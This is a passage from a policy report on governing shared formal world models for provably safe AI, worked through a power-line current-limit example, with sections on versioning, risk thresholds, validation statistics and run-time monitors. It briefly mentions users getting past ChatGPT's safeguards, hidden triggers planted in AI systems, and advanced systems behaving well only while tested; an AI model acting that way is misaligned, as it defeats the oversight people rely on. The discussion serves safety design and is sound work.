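People can easily confuse these decisions, sometimes on purpose. A utility that cannot afford a lower limit on one of its lines has a reason to call the measurements doubtful. An engineer who adds a 20 per cent margin "to be safe" has put a decision about risk into the physical model, where few people will notice it. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving, so a judgement hidden in them could do a lot of harm.

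### A new formula for a power line

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and a hot line sags. Operators therefore limit the current. At a steady temperature, each metre of line loses as much heat as it gains, so the limit is

I_max = √((c + r − s) / R),

where c is the heat that the wind carries away at the highest permitted temperature, r is the heat the line radiates, s is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and R is its resistance per metre.

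Suppose, using invented numbers, that version 4 of a library puts c + r − s at 80 watts per metre for one line, and R at 0.00008 ohms. The limit is then 1,000 amps. Researchers discover that the formula overstates how well the wind cools lines in sheltered valleys. The maintainers merge version 5, which lowers the 80 watts to 70 and the limit to about 935 amps.

Every proof based on version 4 is still a correct proof about version 4. The question is whether anyone should still act on it.

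- The certificate for a battery's charging controller never used the formula, so nothing changes.
- One grid controller's proof only needs the line to carry 900 amps safely. A program can confirm that 935 is enough and reissue the certificate.
- Another controller has a proof that it keeps the current below 960 amps. It could now overheat the line, so its owner needs a stricter controller and a new proof.

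If version 5 had raised the limit, both grid controllers would still have been safe for the line, but their owners might have wanted new ones to use the extra capacity.

It would therefore help if each certificate recorded the weakest assumption its proof needs, such as "this line can carry 900 amps", as well as the version of the model. Many updates would then require only a quick check. Ammann wants the programme's software to check changes incrementally, so that a new fact does not require re-checking the whole database.

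The software could also follow the dependencies from the formula to the affected certificates and notify their owners. Regulators who accepted those certificates also need to know, as do operators of neighbouring grids that rely on power from the line. But a steward can only notify the users it knows about. An operator that keeps its certificates private would have to run the check itself whenever the library changed.

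Anyone should be able to submit measurements that contradict the new formula. The line's owner, the holders of affected certificates and people who would suffer from a failure should also have a right to a written answer. If the owner of the 960-amp controller objects that the change is too expensive, that may be a reason to allow more time, but not to reject the formula. Reviewers should decide whether version 5 is more accurate, while the operator and its regulator decide how quickly to adopt it. If one body decides both, anyone who wants a delay has an incentive to dispute the physics.

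During an appeal, a change that reveals a danger should by default apply provisionally, while a change that relaxes a limit should wait. People could abuse this rule. The owner of a power station at the receiving end of the line, for example, may earn more when the line carries less. A provisional change should therefore lapse after perhaps 60 days unless reviewers confirm it. A lower limit is also not always safer, because losing capacity during a heatwave could force an operator to cut customers off. A warning should therefore make the operator reconsider without automatically switching the controller off.

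If the person who proposed a change had to pay for re-checking, fewer people would report mistakes. The steward could pay for automatic checks, since everybody benefits from them, and each operator could pay for new proofs about its own controllers. Without help from a common fund, small operators may stop updating to new versions. If the steward had to compensate operators that had relied in good faith on a version with errors, it would have a reason to leave those errors in place.

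The library should keep version 4 because investigators of a later accident will want to know what the operator could have known. Each version could be marked current, superseded or withdrawn. Operators could use a superseded version until a deadline, with an extra margin on the current if necessary. A withdrawn version would remain readable, but the checker would not issue new certificates for operation based on it.

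Some model updates also affect the specification. Suppose the specification requires the current to stay below the line's limit, and a later version of the model replaces that limit with a probability of overheating that depends on the wind. Somebody then has to rewrite the specification and choose an acceptable probability. Kolly and Segerie foresee this problem and propose separate version control for preferences, with an operation for updating old ones when the world model gains new concepts. The modellers should not choose the acceptable probability themselves, because that is a decision about risk.

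The example implies at least six rules.

1. Versioning. Each certificate names the exact versions of the model, the specification and the checker that it used.
2. Recorded provenance. Each number comes with its source and its author. Kolly and Segerie would also store stakeholders' approvals, their disapprovals and the discussion.
3. Dependency tracking. Software can list every registered certificate that relies on a given entry.
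4. Named reviewers. They declare their interests, and at least one of them works for neither the author of the change nor a company that profits from it.
5. Appeal. People who took no part in the original decision hear the case by a deadline and publish their reasons.
6. Emergency withdrawal. A duty officer can mark a version as unsafe within hours, and the reviewers must then confirm or reverse this.

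Nobody appears to have run a library of formal world models under such rules. The rules are mostly ordinary practice for software, but a bad decision about a world model could damage a physical system.

### When scientists disagree

Sometimes the evidence does not settle which formula is right. Suppose three research groups' models of wind cooling fit the recordings about equally well but give different values for the limit: 1,000, 935 and 880 amps.

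One option, as in Dalrymple's original plan, is to keep all three and require safety under each, so that the operator stays below 880 amps. The operator can then act before the scientific dispute is settled, but gives up 12 per cent of the capacity that the most optimistic group considers safe. A real grid has many disputed questions, and the controller would have to remain safe even if the worst answer to every one of them were true.

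Adding a model to the collection can never loosen the limit, so anyone who can add one has something close to a veto. Dalrymple also suggested, in comments that Kolly and Segerie published, that stakeholders might supply their own world models as well as their own goals. A stakeholder who wanted less power on the line could then supply a model that is pessimistic about the wind.

A committee could instead choose the 935-amp model. The operator would recover 55 amps and have only one model to deal with. But if the most pessimistic group is right, the certificate would be misleading, and readers couldn't tell from it that the scientists had disagreed. Lobbyists would also have a clear target in the committee's membership, whereas if every rival model counted, they would argue over which models to admit.

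A compromise is to give each model a weight and limit the weighted average of their risk estimates. Suppose the three models put the annual probability of a serious failure at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 10,000. The controller passes if the most pessimistic model has a weight of 0.5 per cent, but fails if that weight is 1 per cent. Few committees could justify choosing one of these weights over the other, so an interested party could change the result by persuading a committee to move the weight by half a percentage point.

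It seems best to set the test for admission in advance. Every group would have to predict the same unseen recordings, and the library would exclude a model only if the results clearly contradicted it. When a decision could cause severe harm, such as the collapse of the grid, operators would need it to be safe under every remaining model. For low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as when to charge a battery, they could use the committee's best estimate. If failures are rare, there may be too little data to exclude any model, and a pessimistic one could stay in the library for years. The committee would then need the power to remove it, with published reasons and a right of appeal.

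The core language allows less room for compromise, because somebody has to choose a single meaning for each statement.

### How much risk is acceptable

A verifier needs a number for the largest acceptable probability of harm. Societies have developed thresholds that engineers can use to judge nuclear plants. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI has no such agreed thresholds, which lets technologists use the language of safety while measuring themselves against speculative thresholds of their own. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the leading AI companies base their decisions on capability thresholds, which concern what a system can do, and often leave out safety margins. A steward that chose the acceptable risk for everybody would face the same legitimacy problem.

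The library can partly avoid choosing how much risk is acceptable. A certificate might show that a controller causes a blackout with a probability of at most 3 in 100,000 a year. Countries could then use the same model and proof but reach different decisions. One that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 could accept the controller, while one that tolerates only 1 in 100,000 could refuse it.

They would still have to agree on what counts as a blackout and what to compare it with. Ammann gives the example of limiting harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. That seems reasonable for a healthy grid, but on a dangerous one it could make a bad controller look acceptable. Someone also has to set a limit on risk for the whole country and divide it up. If a country has 1,000 controllers and each is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure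 that year could be almost 10 per cent without any owner breaking the rules.

ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on such social questions and chose six teams. One topic in Ammann's programme is how to elicit societal risk curves, which show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. A public might tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 or more only once in a million years. The larger accident kills a hundred times as many people but must be a thousand times rarer, so this public is especially averse to disasters. A curve for the whole population can still hide unfairness. *Safety Co-Option* notes that societal and individual risk often conflict, and a remote village at the end of a single line could bear most of the danger without changing the national curve much.

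ARIA has also paid for mathematical work on how to combine people's answers. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, assume that stakeholders can say whether a proposal is acceptable but cannot write down their full preferences. The proposals are mixtures, for example one version of a system for 90 per cent of requests and a more cautious version for the rest. The method works as follows:

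1. Propose a mixture and ask each stakeholder whether it is acceptable.
2. If someone refuses, ask her about each option separately. Then try mixtures of an option she accepts and one she rejects, and halve the range repeatedly until you find where her answer changes. A few such points determine all the mixtures she would accept.
3. Propose a new mixture that satisfies everyone whose limits you have learned, and repeat.

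The method ends with either a mixture that everybody accepts or a proof that none exists. The proof is useful because the parties then know to look for new options, such as a second power line, rather than keep negotiating over the old ones.

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a chatbot with two versions. The cautious one gives harmful replies to 0.1 per cent of risky prompts but refuses 15 per cent of harmless requests. The permissive one gives harmful replies to 0.9 per cent and refuses 3 per cent. A safety team allows at most 0.5 per cent harmful replies and a customer allows at most 10 per cent refusals, and both accept sending 55 per cent of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one. Then a regulator limits harmful replies to 0.3 per cent. Meeting that limit requires sending at least 75 per cent of conversations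 to the cautious version, but the customer accepts at most about 58 per cent. Unless they find a new option, somebody will be dissatisfied.

Teh and Goldberg would choose the mixture that minimises

V_p = ((v₁^p + … + v_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where v_i measures how far the mixture lies from what stakeholder i would accept. With p = 1 this is the average violation, and a larger p gives more weight to the person whose requirement it violates most. The formula does not determine p, so someone still has to decide how much the worst-off stakeholder counts.

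They also prove a limit on what yes-or-no answers can reveal. Suppose a hospital rejects two options so firmly that it refuses any mixture with even a small chance of either. Its answers show exactly what it accepts, but not how quickly its objection grows as those chances rise. Grid operators should expect some stakeholders to answer this way. The method suits a chatbot better than a grid, because a chatbot's errors are spread over many conversations, while one risky day on a grid can affect everyone at once.

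Minorities may need more protection than an average gives them. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options deserve collective consent, for example which actions an autonomous grid may take without human approval. They want to exclude options that have too little support, disproportionately burden a minority, or have a clearly better alternative. Under their basic rule for minorities, a group S among n people can block an option if no member finds it acceptable and the options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − |S|/n of all options. For example, three people out of ten could block one of ten proposed settings if none of them accepts it and all three prefer the same eight others.

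This rule identifies the group responsible for each exclusion, which would help with appeals. But its results depend on who writes the list. If somebody added ten absurd settings that everyone disliked even more, the villagers would prefer only eight of the 20 settings to the one they oppose, and they could no longer block it. The other two tests might still exclude it. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgements of AI, but evidence from people deciding about a real grid would be more useful.

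All these methods take the list of participants as given. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders should be countries, companies, religions or future generations, and how much weight each should have, which no voting rule can settle. People also need time to learn what a risk of 1 in 10,000 means before they vote on it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that large consultations gain breadth but lose depth. Ammann's programme funds a deliberation project led by Aviv Ovadya, though it does not seem to have published a safety specification yet. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and proposes a framework of levels for judging those processes.

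For a grid, a representative panel could hear from engineers and affected residents and then recommend a risk curve. A regulator answerable to elected politicians would adopt or reject it in public, and the steward would record the result and its date.

### Who may see a dangerous model

Publishing a model lets outsiders find its mistakes. But a detailed model of a power grid could show an attacker which lines to cut, and a model of a pathogen could show which changes would make it spread faster. A steward cannot recall a published model, so it has reason to wait when the danger is serious and unclear. Without a deadline for review, however, the wait could become permanent.

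Much of a library can be open. The language, the checker and the general equations for a transformer probably give an attacker little help. The locations, settings and weaknesses of actual equipment are more sensitive. Models of pathogens are harder to divide this way because the general knowledge may itself be dangerous. An institution could leave these models out and use something less informative, like Omohundro's approved list of DNA sequences.

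Users could also send questions to a restricted model without receiving a copy, but this gives limited protection. On a grid with 500 lines, somebody could ask about the loss of every possible pair of lines in 124,750 questions, which is not many for a computer. The steward would have to limit and log the questions, including those from AI agents.

Regulators could sometimes check a certificate without seeing the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Ammann lists these proofs as relevant existing work, and her programme funds a team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre working on privacy-preserving verification. A trusted inspector would still have to compare the secret model with the plant and confirm that the proof was about that same model.

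Secrecy also complicates emergency withdrawal. A public notice that a certain line overheats above 935 amps would help an attacker as well as an operator. The steward should tell the affected operators first and publish the details once they have had time to respond. If it never publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether it handles errors well.

### How the four vehicles would decide

The director decides in an ARPA-style programme, and the non-profit board decides in a focused research organisation. A consortium's members vote, and the maintainers of an open-source project look for consensus. None of these bodies has had to make all four decisions about world models, so the comparison below is inferred from how they work.

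| Decision | Director's ruling | Non-profit board | Members' ballot | Maintainers' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core language | Fast and coherent | Coherent, but may favour the team's own product | Slow, but gives existing users a say | Works if the group is small and has similar aims |
| Empirical content | Can end a deadlock, but nobody knows every field | Needs outside experts | Members may vote for the cheaper answer | Well informed, but short of reviewers |
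| Acceptable risk | Lacks a mandate from those affected | Lacks a mandate from those affected | Represents those who pay | Represents those who contribute |
| Access | Fast, but ends with the programme | Clear responsibility, but may hide mistakes | Involves too many interested parties | Hard to combine with public discussion |

A director can choose between competing designs for the core language while few people depend on them. Once utilities have built certificates on the language, they should have a vote on changes, but vendors should not have a veto like OMG's.

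Maintainers are best placed to judge empirical content if they include people who know the equipment. Mathlib's maintainers mostly manage without votes, but the definitions they accept don't limit how much current a company can carry on its power lines. Decisions about a grid model could, so its maintainers would need an appeals panel with no financial interest in the result. A ballot seems the worst way to settle empirical content, because a majority of utilities could vote for the formula that lets them carry more current.

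None of the four has a good claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. A director at a public agency is at least indirectly accountable to a government, but the government appointed her to run research. Each of these bodies could pay for deliberation, supply the technical evidence, and leave the decision to a public authority.

A board is probably best suited to making decisions about access, because somebody has to take legal responsibility for a decision made partly in private. For similar reasons, ARIA asked applicants for its cancelled non-profit award about release and security. An outside auditor should be able to see what the board has withheld and publish how often the board has refused access.

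All four designs need a separate procedure for emergencies. A ten-week ballot is too slow when a formula is causing power lines to overheat, and volunteers may be unavailable. A consortium or an open-source project would have to authorise a paid duty officer in advance to withdraw a formula, and be able to dismiss the officer for misusing that authority.

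## How formal models would be checked against reality

A duty officer can withdraw a formula only after somebody finds out it is wrong. A proof checker can't find that out, and even a small discrepancy between the model and the real grid can remove most of the value of a very strong proof.

### From risk in the model to risk on the grid

Suppose a certificate covers one day of a grid controller's operation. Let Q be the model's probability distribution over everything that might happen that day with the controller in charge, and let P be the true distribution. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any single event:

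d = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Harm is one of these events. If the verifier has proved that Q(harm) is at most e, it follows that

P(harm) ≤ Q(harm) + d ≤ e + d.

Now suppose the verifier has proved that, in the model, the controller causes a blackout with a probability of at most one in a million a day, and suppose the model's daily blackout probability is within 0.01 of the real one. The real probability is then at most 0.010001, so the proof supports a claim of only about one in a hundred. That would mean a blackout every 100 days instead of about every 2,700 years. Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change the real-world bound.

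This is a worst case, because the real risk is that high only if the model underestimates the probability of harm by the full distance d. The distance also includes errors that don't matter. If the model predicts exactly 230.0 volts and the real voltage is always 230.1, the two distributions never overlap and d is 1, the largest possible value. Modellers should therefore describe outcomes in no more detail than the specification needs, for example by whether the voltage stayed within its limits. They can also deliberately overestimate the probability of harm. If the model's probability of harm is at least as high as the real one, the real risk is at most e, however wrong the model is about everything else.

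But d grows with time. If the model's distribution for each step is within ε of the truth, d can reach 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or roughly nε, over n steps. This is another form of the per-step calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so keeping d below one in a million over a day would require an ε of about one in 86 billion. The distance also depends on who controls the grid. A model that matched the grid for years under human operators may fit badly once an AI controller takes actions they never took.

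A faulty specification also adds to the risk. If s is the probability of an outcome that the specification allows but people would call harmful, the bound becomes e + d + s.

### How many trials a small probability needs

Engineers can estimate these quantities by testing. If a system's failure probability is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

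Three hundred trials without a failure support an upper bound of one in a hundred on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million needs about three million such trials, which would take more than 8,000 years if each trial is a day on one grid. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million bound would then need about 4.7 million days.

The same rule applies to tests of the model. If its predictions contained no serious error over 300 days, the chance of one on a similar day is probably below one in a hundred. That is roughly the discrepancy assumed in the grid example, and establishing even that would take most of a year.

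Self-driving cars are the best-studied case of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive before their driving record alone could show that they were safe. They used 2013 rates for human drivers as the benchmark and a 95 per cent confidence level throughout.

| What the test has to establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
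|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety through test driving alone before releasing them. They also considered their figures optimistic, partly because human driving improves. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

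Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the smallest of the figures for deaths. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. About 4,000 cars carrying paying passengers drove those miles, so most of the evidence arrived after release. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's cars in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell, and died after another car hit him. Since the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, this one should count too, which raises the minimum to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

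The evidence on injuries is much better, because injuries are more common and the difference between Waymo and human drivers is large. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million of the miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A grid operator can expect the same pattern, with good statistics on small voltage violations after a year or two and almost none on grid collapse.

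A formal model can reduce the number of trials needed by combining the results of tests on separate parts. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues about redundant sensors, if each of two components fails at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Three thousand clean tests on each of two circuit breakers would therefore support a double-failure rate of one in a million, which would take three million tests to support directly. This is probably the strongest argument for building world models, since it lets engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters from a feasible number of tests. But independence is an assumption of the model. If a heatwave disables both breakers on one day in 10,000, the real risk is at least a hundred times higher, and the tests on individual breakers would not have revealed it.

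### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the future will resemble them, and neither assumption is safe on a grid. A thousand uneventful days that include only 30 distinct weather patterns may be closer to 30 trials than to a thousand, which would raise the bound from 0.3 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The rule fails completely when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose one command sequence in a billion makes the controller shut down a substation. Three million random tests would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it, while an attacker who has worked out the sequence can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer can even hide a trigger in an AI system so that it is cryptographically hard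 to detect. Some researchers also worry that an advanced system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Passing any number of such tests would then be little evidence of how the system would behave afterwards.

Conditions also change without malice, sometimes because of the system being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to the cars. Similarly, an operator who trusts a certified controller may run the lines closer to their limits, and the record from the cautious years would no longer apply. Waymo is a milder example. It compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets in cities that get no significant snow, so the results are little help in judging how the cars would do on a freeway or in a blizzard. In May 2026, according to *Data*, the company paused its freeway service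 in several cities to fix how the cars handle construction sites.

Modelling the attacker nondeterministically partly solves the problem, but someone still has to check that the list of possible actions is complete, and random testing does this poorly.

### Blind prediction

Testing alone can't support claims of very small probabilities, so a validation body would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. A good first test is whether a model can predict events its builders have not seen.

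Protein scientists have tested their models against unpublished experimental results since 1994. Every two years the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, collect proteins whose three-dimensional structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and must submit their predictions before the structures are published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. A team can't adjust its method to fit the answers or report only the proteins on which it did well. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of everyone else in 2020, people with no connection to the company could vouch for the result.

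Power grids would suit a contest like this because disturbances are fairly frequent and instruments record them. The organiser might hold back 100 recordings, tell each team the state of the grid just before each fault, and ask for the voltages and frequencies over the next 30 seconds. CASP mainly rewards predictions that come close, but a contest about safety should ask each team for a range of possible responses and check whether the recording stayed inside it. Wide ranges should be penalised so that a team can't win by giving a range that covers every outcome.

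If a model's ranges contained all 100 recordings, the chance of a miss on a similar disturbance would probably be below 3 per cent. That would be a good result for an engineering model, but 3 per cent is 30,000 times too large to support a claim of one in a million. The recordings would also describe a grid under human control. To learn how the grid responds to an unfamiliar controller, the organiser would need the owners to make deliberate changes, such as varying a generator's output on a quiet night.

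### Comparing models with each other

Climate projections for 2100 can't be tested against withheld answers, because the outcomes aren't known yet. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has asked climate modelling groups to run the same experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year, and to publish the output in a common format. Other researchers can then trace a difference in warming between two models to, say, how they treat clouds.

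Comparing models in this way can reveal errors without new measurements. If two models are a distance D apart, at least one of them must be at least D/2 from the truth, because otherwise they would be closer together. Suppose one grid model gives a 1 per cent chance that a line overheats in a heatwave and another gives 5 per cent. The models are at least four percentage points apart, so at least one is two points or more from the truth. Any certificate that uses either model to claim a one-in-a-million risk then needs a good explanation of why the error lies in the other model.

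Agreement between models is much less informative, because they may share a mistake. Climate groups use many of the same theories and sometimes the same code. The spread between models is not a reliable measure of uncertainty either. In CMIP's sixth round, several models projected considerably more warming than other evidence supported, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used observations to narrow its 2021 projections instead of weighting every model equally. Comparing grid models would be a cheap way to decide where to spend money on measurements.

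### Standards for credibility

Even a model with a good record can be dangerous when misused. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests the model was based on. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because they believed the model overestimated damage. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

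NASA first issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008. Under it, analysts have to report how credible their results are along with the results. They grade factors such as the model's validation, the quality of its inputs and its history of use.

V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for medical devices, requires stronger evidence for a model when relying on it carries more risk. Analysts first state the question they want to answer and how the model will help answer it. They then judge the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. By the same reasoning, a grid model good enough for scheduling a battery might need several more years of testing before an operator used it to raise the limit on the only line into a city.

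Zhang and colleagues would similarly tie safeguards for learned world models to the setting in which people use them, because developers can easily game or outgrow thresholds set for each type of model. They also warn that an error in a simulated environment passes unnoticed into every system trained in it and every certification based on it. A shared library would have the same weakness, since hundreds of certificates could depend on one formula for how power lines cool.

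A credibility grade records that people carried out suitable checks, but it doesn't provide a value for d, and a company could fill in the forms without learning much. Asking about intended use is still valuable. Each model in a library could include its tested range of conditions, such as air temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees, and the software could block certificates for operation outside that range. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent the conditions under which those models apply.

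### Attacking the specification

A specification is harder to test than a model, because no instrument measures what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes this point about software, where only the user can say whether a specification is right. It recommends using examples to check that a specification is sound, meaning it accepts every correct result, and complete, meaning it also rejects incorrect ones. A tester can produce incorrect results by altering correct ones.

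One of his examples is a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element in the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an automated test then found that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. Across the evaluation, such tests found five faulty specifications or labels that human reviewers had missed.

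A grid specification could have the same gap. If it requires only that no line overheats, a controller can meet it by cutting off every customer. Testers could first check that the specification accepts recordings of days that operators considered acceptable. They could then alter the recordings, for example by leaving one village without power for six hours, and count how many altered versions the specification rejects. The method's value depends on the alterations, which Lahiri says should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

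Residents and control-room staff can help check a formal model without reading any logic. In TiCoder, an AI model writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. The user then says which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, people who used it judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without it. A validation team could similarly compare two draft specifications for a grid and show operators only the situations that one allows and the other forbids.

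People should also attack the specification directly, as HACMS's hackers attacked its drones. The team could pay a bonus to anyone who finds a plan that meets every formal requirement but that an experienced operator would refuse to carry out. If nobody found such a plan in a month, that would be encouraging, but it would mostly show that this group had run out of ideas.

### Deployment in stages

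Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with new testing methods. They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. Waymo has expanded from city to city in roughly this way, although it sets much of the pace itself.

For a grid controller, the stages might be as follows.

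1. The controller makes recommendations and human operators ignore them. Engineers compare its predictions with what happens.
2. It controls a few batteries, within limits so narrow that the worst mistake would affect one street.
3. It controls a district, and people can disconnect it at any time.
4. It controls the region.

At each stage, the damage a failure could do should stay in proportion to the evidence so far. After 1,000 clean days, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent a day, which is tolerable if a failure cuts power to one street for an hour but not if it could black out a country. The first stage can't show how the grid responds to the controller, because nobody follows its advice. Each later stage also changes the conditions. Ten controllers that work well alone may interact in ways the earlier tests didn't cover, so the 1,000 days would be weaker evidence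 after the expansion.

### Run-time monitoring and a backup

Validation before deployment can miss a lot, so Ammann describes cyber-physical applications that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers their combined behaviour. On a power grid, the model would continually predict a range for the next instrument readings, and the monitor would compare the actual readings with that range. If they fell outside it, the monitor would switch control to the simpler, more cautious backup, which might stop trading power and hold the batteries in reserve.

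The gain can be large. Suppose, to keep it simple, that all of d comes from episodes in which the grid visibly departs from the model, and let r be the probability that the monitor and the backup fail to prevent harm in such an episode. The bound then falls from e + d to

e + r × d.

If r and d are both one in a hundred, the real risk is at most about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than without the monitor. About 300 clean days would support the value of d, and about 300 successful handovers would support the value of r. Testing the complete system for the same result would take 30,000 days.

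This calculation has the same weakness as the one for circuit breakers. Engineers have to stage the 300 handovers, and they can stage only the surprises they have thought of. The real surprises may be the kind the monitor is worst at noticing. A model may also be accurate in everyday operation and still badly underestimate the chance of a collapse. The readings would then look normal until the collapse had begun, leaving the backup perhaps a few seconds to act.

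A cautious backup can still endanger others. Disconnecting protects a generator, but generators that disconnected rapidly contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal. If 50 controllers shared a faulty model and all switched to their backups in the same second, the switch could cause a disturbance. The certificate would have to cover this case. False alarms are a more ordinary problem, because operators will be tempted to turn off a monitor that takes over twice a week for no good reason.

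Each handover also shows when and where the model was wrong, usually before anybody was hurt. A steward that collected reports of handovers from every user of a model would learn about d much faster than any one operator could.

### Four duties for a validation body

None of these methods works well if the people who built a model also run the tests. They know which cases it handles badly, and their funding may depend on a good result. An institution for world models would therefore need to assign at least four duties to somebody else.

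The validators should be a separate team with their own budget, and should report to someone other than the head of modelling. They still need to understand the model well, so they shouldn't be completely isolated from the modellers. One solution is to let them attend the modellers' meetings but never work on a model they will later judge.

The validators should keep some recordings hidden from the modellers. These recordings become a weaker test each time they are used, because modellers can learn a little about them from every published score. A bad model can also pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and a team submits 20, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, assuming the results are independent. CASP avoids this by using new proteins in each round, and a grid contest would similarly need a steady supply of new disturbances.

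**Published failures.** The reports should include cases in which the grid left the predicted range and nothing bad happened, along with how often the model was in use. Totals alone are not enough. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that companies can use safety dashboards as public relations, playing down unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo, the driverless-car company, publishes more than totals. It bases its comparison on crash reports that the US government has required since 2021, and lists the reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Even so, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) considers present data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, Infobae reports.

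The validators should be able to start an emergency withdrawal of a model themselves, since they will often be the first to know that it is wrong. If they can only advise, a steward whose customers object may delay the withdrawal.

Modellers will sometimes resent these checks, and sometimes with good reason. A validator who is blamed for every missed error but never for holding back a useful model will tend to hold back too many. A right of appeal, like the one for other changes to the library, would help somewhat.

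### Which vehicles could sustain this

An ARPA-style programme can probably set up validation better than the other kinds of institution. Its director already controls who tests the work and who keeps their funding, and could also start the blind contest and pay for the first set of hidden recordings. But the contest would need a new host after a few years.

A focused research organisation (FRO) could build the instruments and the test grid, which are well-defined products. It is a poor judge of its own model because its donors measure it by its milestones, so an outside team should hold the recordings those milestones depend on. An FRO devoted only to validation would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would still need a successor after about five years.

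Standards consortia last long enough to own a credibility standard for grid models, and their members have the expertise to write one. They seem less suited to publishing failures, because many voting members would be vendors of the products that failed. The unfinished conformance tests for SysML v2 also suggest that members don't always prioritise testing. A consortium could reasonably own the standard while another body applies it.

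An open-source foundation is a better permanent host. It could run a contest every year, keep the results and collect reports of handovers from everyone who uses a model. Its culture already favours publishing mistakes. But hidden data and private warnings are hard to reconcile with doing everything in public. The foundation would also have to pay a validation team and protect it from both the maintainers and the largest donors.

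None of the four institutional designs can make a power station take part in a test, or stop a utility from using a model that the library has withdrawn. Tests became compulsory on the western American grid after 1996, and the public can examine the crashes of self-driving cars largely because a federal order requires companies to report them. The most plausible arrangement is therefore a permanent validation body, separate from the model builders and backed by a regulator that can demand data and refuse certificates. The body could be part of a foundation or a public laboratory. Its independence would probably not last if it depended on fees from the companies whose models it tested and those companies could choose a more lenient tester.

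## What it would cost and how many people it would take

An independent validation body and the teams whose models it tests both need money. Nobody appears to have published a detailed budget for formalising even one domain, so an estimate has to start from other projects. The most useful comparisons are a particle accelerator, an operating-system kernel and a mathematics textbook.

### The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider

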